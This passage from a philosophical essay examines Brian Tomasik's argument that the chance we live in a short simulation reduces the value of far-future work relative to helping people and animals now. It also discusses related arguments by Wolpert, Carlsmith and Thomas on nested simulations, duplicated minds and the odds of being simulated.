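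Some simulations may be long, and their inhabitants would have a far future to influence. But the simulators' computing power limits the size of that future. A civilisation that can create N sent-years can create at most N sent-years of simulated far future, and Tomasik guesses that it would create closer to N/100. Long simulations would then add about 1% to the value of far-future work. They would be a greater problem for his argument if they replaced the short ones. If simulators ran only complete histories, and the stage before colonisation made up 10^-20 of the experience in each, F would be no more than 10^-20. Tomasik replies, as he does to any tiny F, that nobody can be confident it is so small.

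Long simulations may also contain short ones, because a simulated civilisation could run simulations of its own. Tomasik expects these to get smaller or shorter at each level. He quotes a calculation based on the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe could process 10^92 bits of information. If every world ran a million simulations, there would be 10^96 of them after sixteen levels, or ten thousand for every bit the universe could process.

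Others share this expectation. *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016) reports an audience member's remark that a simulated civilisation has less computing power than the one simulating it. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *On whether we’re living in a simulation*, adds that if we are simulated, our simulators presumably live in a larger universe than ours and so cannot be our descendants, though Tomasik's argument does not require them to be.

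Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, denies that deeper levels must be weaker. He divides a universe into a computer and everything outside it, and defines one universe as simulating another if its computer can work out the other's state at any chosen future time. He proves that a universe can simulate itself, including its computer, if its laws are computable and its computer can run any program. The proof uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene about programs that refer to their own code. The simulated computer runs the same simulation, and so on without end, so no level is less powerful than the one above it.

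The simulation always lags behind the universe, though. If by noon the computer had finished describing the universe as it is at noon, its memory would have to hold a description of both everything outside the computer and the memory itself, so the memory would have to be longer than itself.

Wolpert assumes that the computer's memory can grow without limit, and he puts no cap on how long the work takes. Tomasik expects simulations to be short because computing power is scarce, and if it is, the levels of simulation still have to share it. The theorem is relevant to a case Tomasik treats separately, in which the basement has unlimited computing power. Simulators there who cared only about science might run every possible history in full and look up whichever part they wanted. Tomasik replies that civilisations inside those histories would run simulations too, and that most of our copies would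 be in those inner simulations. But this reply works only if the inner simulations are short, and if power is unlimited at every level, their makers could also run complete histories. Most copies might then have long futures, and the fanatic's ratio would return. Tomasik reasonably calls this case extremely speculative.

Self-simulation also makes it hard to say how many copies of us there are. Wolpert thinks this may make it impossible to put a probability on being simulated. Tomasik avoids the difficulty by considering only a finite part of the universe.

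### Who else is in them

Hanson's simulated party contained only the guests and a few people visible from the building. Tomasik calls a simulation like that "solipsish", and one with just one detailed mind "solipsist". F excludes both and counts only non-solipsish simulations, in which most of the people and animals who seem to exist are simulated in some detail.

With the computing power needed to simulate everyone on Earth, simulators could instead run about seven billion solipsist simulations, each containing only one mind. That would be a reason for you to be selfish only if they chose you as the mind in many of them. If they divided the simulations equally among everyone alive, you would get one copy, the same as in a single full simulation. Tomasik thinks simulators with a special interest in you are probably rare. He also doubts that other people are easy to fake. Your friends have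 to behave convincingly, which depends on their dealings with friends of their own, so it may be simplest to simulate everybody at once.

Animals are easier to leave out. Simulators might model wildlife in detail only while someone is watching, and use crude models for plankton or life underground. Tomasik suggests that there might be 5 or 20 times as many solipsish simulations without animals as simulations with them. In simulations without animals, trying to help wild animals achieves nothing, but being kind to someone in the same room still does some good. He thinks this may be the first good reason anyone has found for giving slightly more weight to those near us. He still considers helping animals very important, unless simulations without them outnumber simulations with them by many orders of magnitude.

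Simulators could save computing power by leaving out detailed animals. One of Tomasik's examples has 10,000 sent-years of wild-animal experience for every human one. Suppose that the computing power needed is proportional to the amount of experience, and that simulators divide it equally between complete Earths and Earths with people but no detailed animals. There would then be about 10,000 times as many Earths without detailed animals as complete ones. Compared with using all the computing power on complete Earths, this halves the value of helping animals and multiplies the value of helping people by about 5,000. Far-future work gains only a factor of two relative to helping animals, so the split mostly affects the choice between helping people and helping animals. However, if oceans and weather use most of the computing power, leaving out the animals saves little.

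Tomasik also considers whether monitoring wild animals could create suffering by forcing the simulators to add detail. He supposes a 50% chance that the animals on a hectare are simulated in detail anyway, in which case monitoring helps people reduce the animals' suffering by 10%. He also supposes a 5% chance that monitoring causes the detail, creating 90% of the normal suffering where there was almost none. The expected benefit is 5% of the normal suffering and the expected harm is 4.5%, so monitoring does hardly any good on balance.

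### Spare computing power

Some of the short-term work that interests Tomasik aims to reduce the number of wild animals, for example by replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. In a simulation, having fewer animals may free up computing power. The simulators could use it to run more Earths, where most of the neurons belong to invertebrates with short and possibly painful lives.

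Tomasik finds this worrying because it could erase almost all the benefit of reducing wildlife. In his example, if people reduced wildlife by 90% and the simulators spent a fixed budget entirely on minds, the simulators could run 9.991 times as many Earths. Every 10,000 sent-years of wild-animal experience would then fall only to 9,991.

The loss is smaller if most of the computing is used for lifeless things. If soil, weather and currents take up 99% of it, halving plant life reduces the computing needed for an Earth by only 0.5%. Simulators with a scientific question may also have no use for extra runs. They might use the freed computing power for computations with less suffering in them, though Tomasik admits they might choose something worse. More humane slaughter avoids the problem, because it prevents terrible experiences without greatly reducing the computing needed to simulate the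 world. So the problem is a reason to prefer some short-term projects to others, and it hardly affects the case for those that improve lives without reducing their number.

### Effects on the simulators' world

Far-future work might still matter in a short simulation if the simulators learned something from it, as Vallinder suggested in 2013. Tomasik doubts this. Simulators who wanted discoveries would do better to build artificial researchers than worlds full of primates, few of whom do science. If they want only to see how civilisations develop, we have no particular reason to act one way rather than another. Our world would be one run among many, and they would learn about as much from it as from one response to a survey of 5,000 people. We might not even want to help them, since their values could be opposed to ours.

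The survey comparison is hard to reconcile with the rest of Tomasik's argument. If your copies all choose as you do, you are filling in all of their responses and may change the result. Someone who counts copies when helping a neighbour has to count them here too. The simulators' world may also be far larger than ours appears to be, in which case even a slight influence on it could outweigh everything in his formula.

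But nobody knows which actions would improve the simulators' world. For all we know, the simulators would learn as much from how we treat animals now as from how we try to prevent extinction. Until we know which would help them more, a large possible effect on them is no reason to prefer either kind of work. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority*, Carlsmith (2022) notes that a loose enough definition of longtermism might count effects on the level of reality that is simulating us. But in practice, longtermists aim to help future people in our own part of the universe, which most of our copies still couldn't do.

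### Consciousness and duplicates

If simulated people feel nothing, being kind to them does no good. But Tomasik points out that most minds in the far future would probably be digital too, so anyone who denies that such minds matter should also care less about the far future.

To add doubt about digital consciousness to Tomasik's formula, let p be the probability that digital minds are conscious, and suppose the whole far future is digital. Short-term work is then worth E + pNF, and far-future work is worth pNTD. As long as pNF is much larger than E, p cancels and the ratio of far-future to short-term value is still about T × D/F. For example, if N/E is 10^30, F is 10^-6 and p is one in a million, pNF is still 10^18 times E.

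The value of short-term work would fall more than that of far-future work if biological people settled space in large numbers, or if simulators made only some of the people in a simulation conscious. The essay *Our Reality* raises the second possibility, suggesting that many of the people around us might not be conscious.

Someone might accept that simulated people are conscious but hold that a thousand identical lives matter no more than one. Helping the same person in a thousand simulations would then do a thousandth as much good as Tomasik thinks. The far future would lose the same share of its value only if its minds were duplicated as often, and he concedes that future civilisations might deliberately make every mind different. This objection could therefore restore much of the fanatic's advantage, whereas denying that digital minds are conscious does not.

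Tomasik's best answer to the objection that duplicates add no moral value is that copies need not be identical. A simulated person can make the same choices as you even if some of their neurons fire differently, and simulators have little reason to run exactly the same history twice. A critic could reply that near-duplicates also count for little, but would then have to say that the horrible deaths of two identical twins with similar lives are less bad than those of two unrelated people. Tomasik also repeats Bostrom's argument that if the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere whatever we do, so if duplicates added nothing, we could never cause any pain or pleasure.

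Another proposal gives less weight to minds that are harder to locate. A program that picks out a simulated human has to specify the planet, the computer and the run, so it is longer than one that picks out a biological human. If every extra bit halves a mind's weight, all the copies in 2^k simulations together count for about as much as one, because it takes k bits to specify which simulation a copy is in. But people in a crowded future are hard to locate too, and Tomasik does not work out whether this weighting reduces the value of short-term or far-future work more.

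### What simulators would want to run

Most simulated characters people have created so far are in computer games and are nothing like our ancestors. Games also tend to be about battles and adventures, so an office worker at a keyboard would be an odd thing to simulate. Some critics conclude that we cannot know what our simulators want. They imagine a zergling, one of the insect-like soldiers in the game *StarCraft*, trying to work out why its world exists. It would see a nearly flat world and could hardly guess that people play with it for fun. Our simulators may be as far beyond us as we are beyond the zergling, and may have simulators of their own. On this view, F is undefined rather than small, and any number put into the formula is arbitrary.

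This is a good reason to distrust 10^-6, but it does not help the fanatic, who needs F to be almost exactly zero. The values of N, T and D also depend on what advanced civilisations want. Someone who thinks it is hopeless to guess at F should think the same about guessing how much good a far-future project will do.

A 2026 version of this doubt is that Bostrom's argument depends on an unstated assumption that civilisations mostly simulate their ancestors rather than other thinking beings. Many other simulations would show signs of being artificial, such as a missing history or visible simulators, whereas our world has a coherent past going back to the Big Bang. That may lower our confidence that we are simulated. It matters less to Tomasik's ratio, because nobody in an obviously artificial world sees what we see, so nobody there is a copy of us. Such worlds lower F only by using up experience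 that might have gone to simulated Earths.

The same critic also doubts that a superintelligent AI would have a strong reason to simulate us when it could do so much else with its resources. If the critic is right, F is lower. But *Our Reality* suggests that an AI built to make paperclips might simulate evolved species to learn what sort of AIs they create, and so what rivals or trading partners it is likely to meet in space. Those simulations would cover our period and could stop soon afterwards, as Tomasik's argument requires.

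### Two revisions of the simulation argument

Carlsmith argues that we should be highly confident that at least one of these is true: simulated beings of certain types do not greatly outnumber the rest, or we are simulated. He prefers to defend this without empirical assumptions, such as how much computing power advanced civilisations will have. In an earlier online version of the chapter, he used his bookshelf to explain why. If our usual picture of the world is correct, future simulations of our time will contain different rooms with different books, because nobody will have kept a record of his. He can see his own books, so on that picture he is not in one of those simulations. He thought the better argument starts from other possible worlds with a similar structure, in which a simulated person does see exactly those books. If such worlds were about as likely to begin with, he cannot rule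 them out by looking at the shelf.

This changes the reasons for thinking we are simulated, and perhaps how confident we should be, but it does not lower F. Tomasik assumes that a detailed simulation of Earth in 2016 contains about seven billion people, one of whom is you. But simulators with poor records would create people who only resembled you and might choose differently. His ratio is unaffected if people who match you exactly are as rare on real planets as on simulated ones, but he gives only a rough argument that they are.

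In his thesis, Carlsmith also argues that simulation arguments cast doubt on the picture of the world behind longtermism, in which we live very early in the history of a civilisation that will one day fill the accessible universe. He suspects that the kind of philosophy that led people to longtermism will lead them on to stranger priorities or leave them perplexed.

Bostrom's argument can make us only as confident that we are simulated as we are that most people are simulated. Teruji Thomas makes a stronger claim in *Simulation Expectation*, which the Global Priorities Institute has summarised. He proves that the odds that we are simulated are at least as high as the expected number of simulated people for each real one, calculated on the supposition that we are not simulated. Our descendants may never run simulations of worlds like ours, but if they do, they may run a great many, so this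 expected number is very high. For example, a 1% chance of a million simulated histories gives an expected ratio of 10,000, and so odds of at least 10,000 to 1.

Thomas's argument raises our confidence that we are simulated and takes F as given. In the earlier example, with a 1% chance that F is 10^-4 rather than zero, the expected ratio is 10^24, so the chance of not being simulated is at most about 10^-24. That limits the advantage of far-future work to about a million even for a single individual, just as counting copies does. If Thomas is right, people can no longer remain fanatics by refusing to count copies.

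But his starting point is open to doubt. In this example, if simulations are common, nearly everyone is in one. So if you suppose that you are not simulated, you have overwhelming evidence that simulations are rare. The chance that they are common drops from 1% to about 10^-28, and the expected ratio drops from 10^24 to 0.01. Under Thomas's theorem, the chance that we are simulated can then be as low as about 1%.

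Another difficulty discussed in the summary is which worlds to compare ours with. Our world seems to be more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless for much of that time. Few simulations will really include billions of empty years, so if we count only worlds that are truly that old, simulated people may not be the majority. If we ignore the age of the world, we leave out relevant evidence. We could count all worlds that look old, whether or not they really are, but then we have to treat all our evidence as appearances, including evidence about simulations. We might then learn very little from finding a laboratory that seemed to be running billions of simulations. If it really were running them, that could be evidence that we are not simulated, because most simulations probably do not contain simulations of their own.
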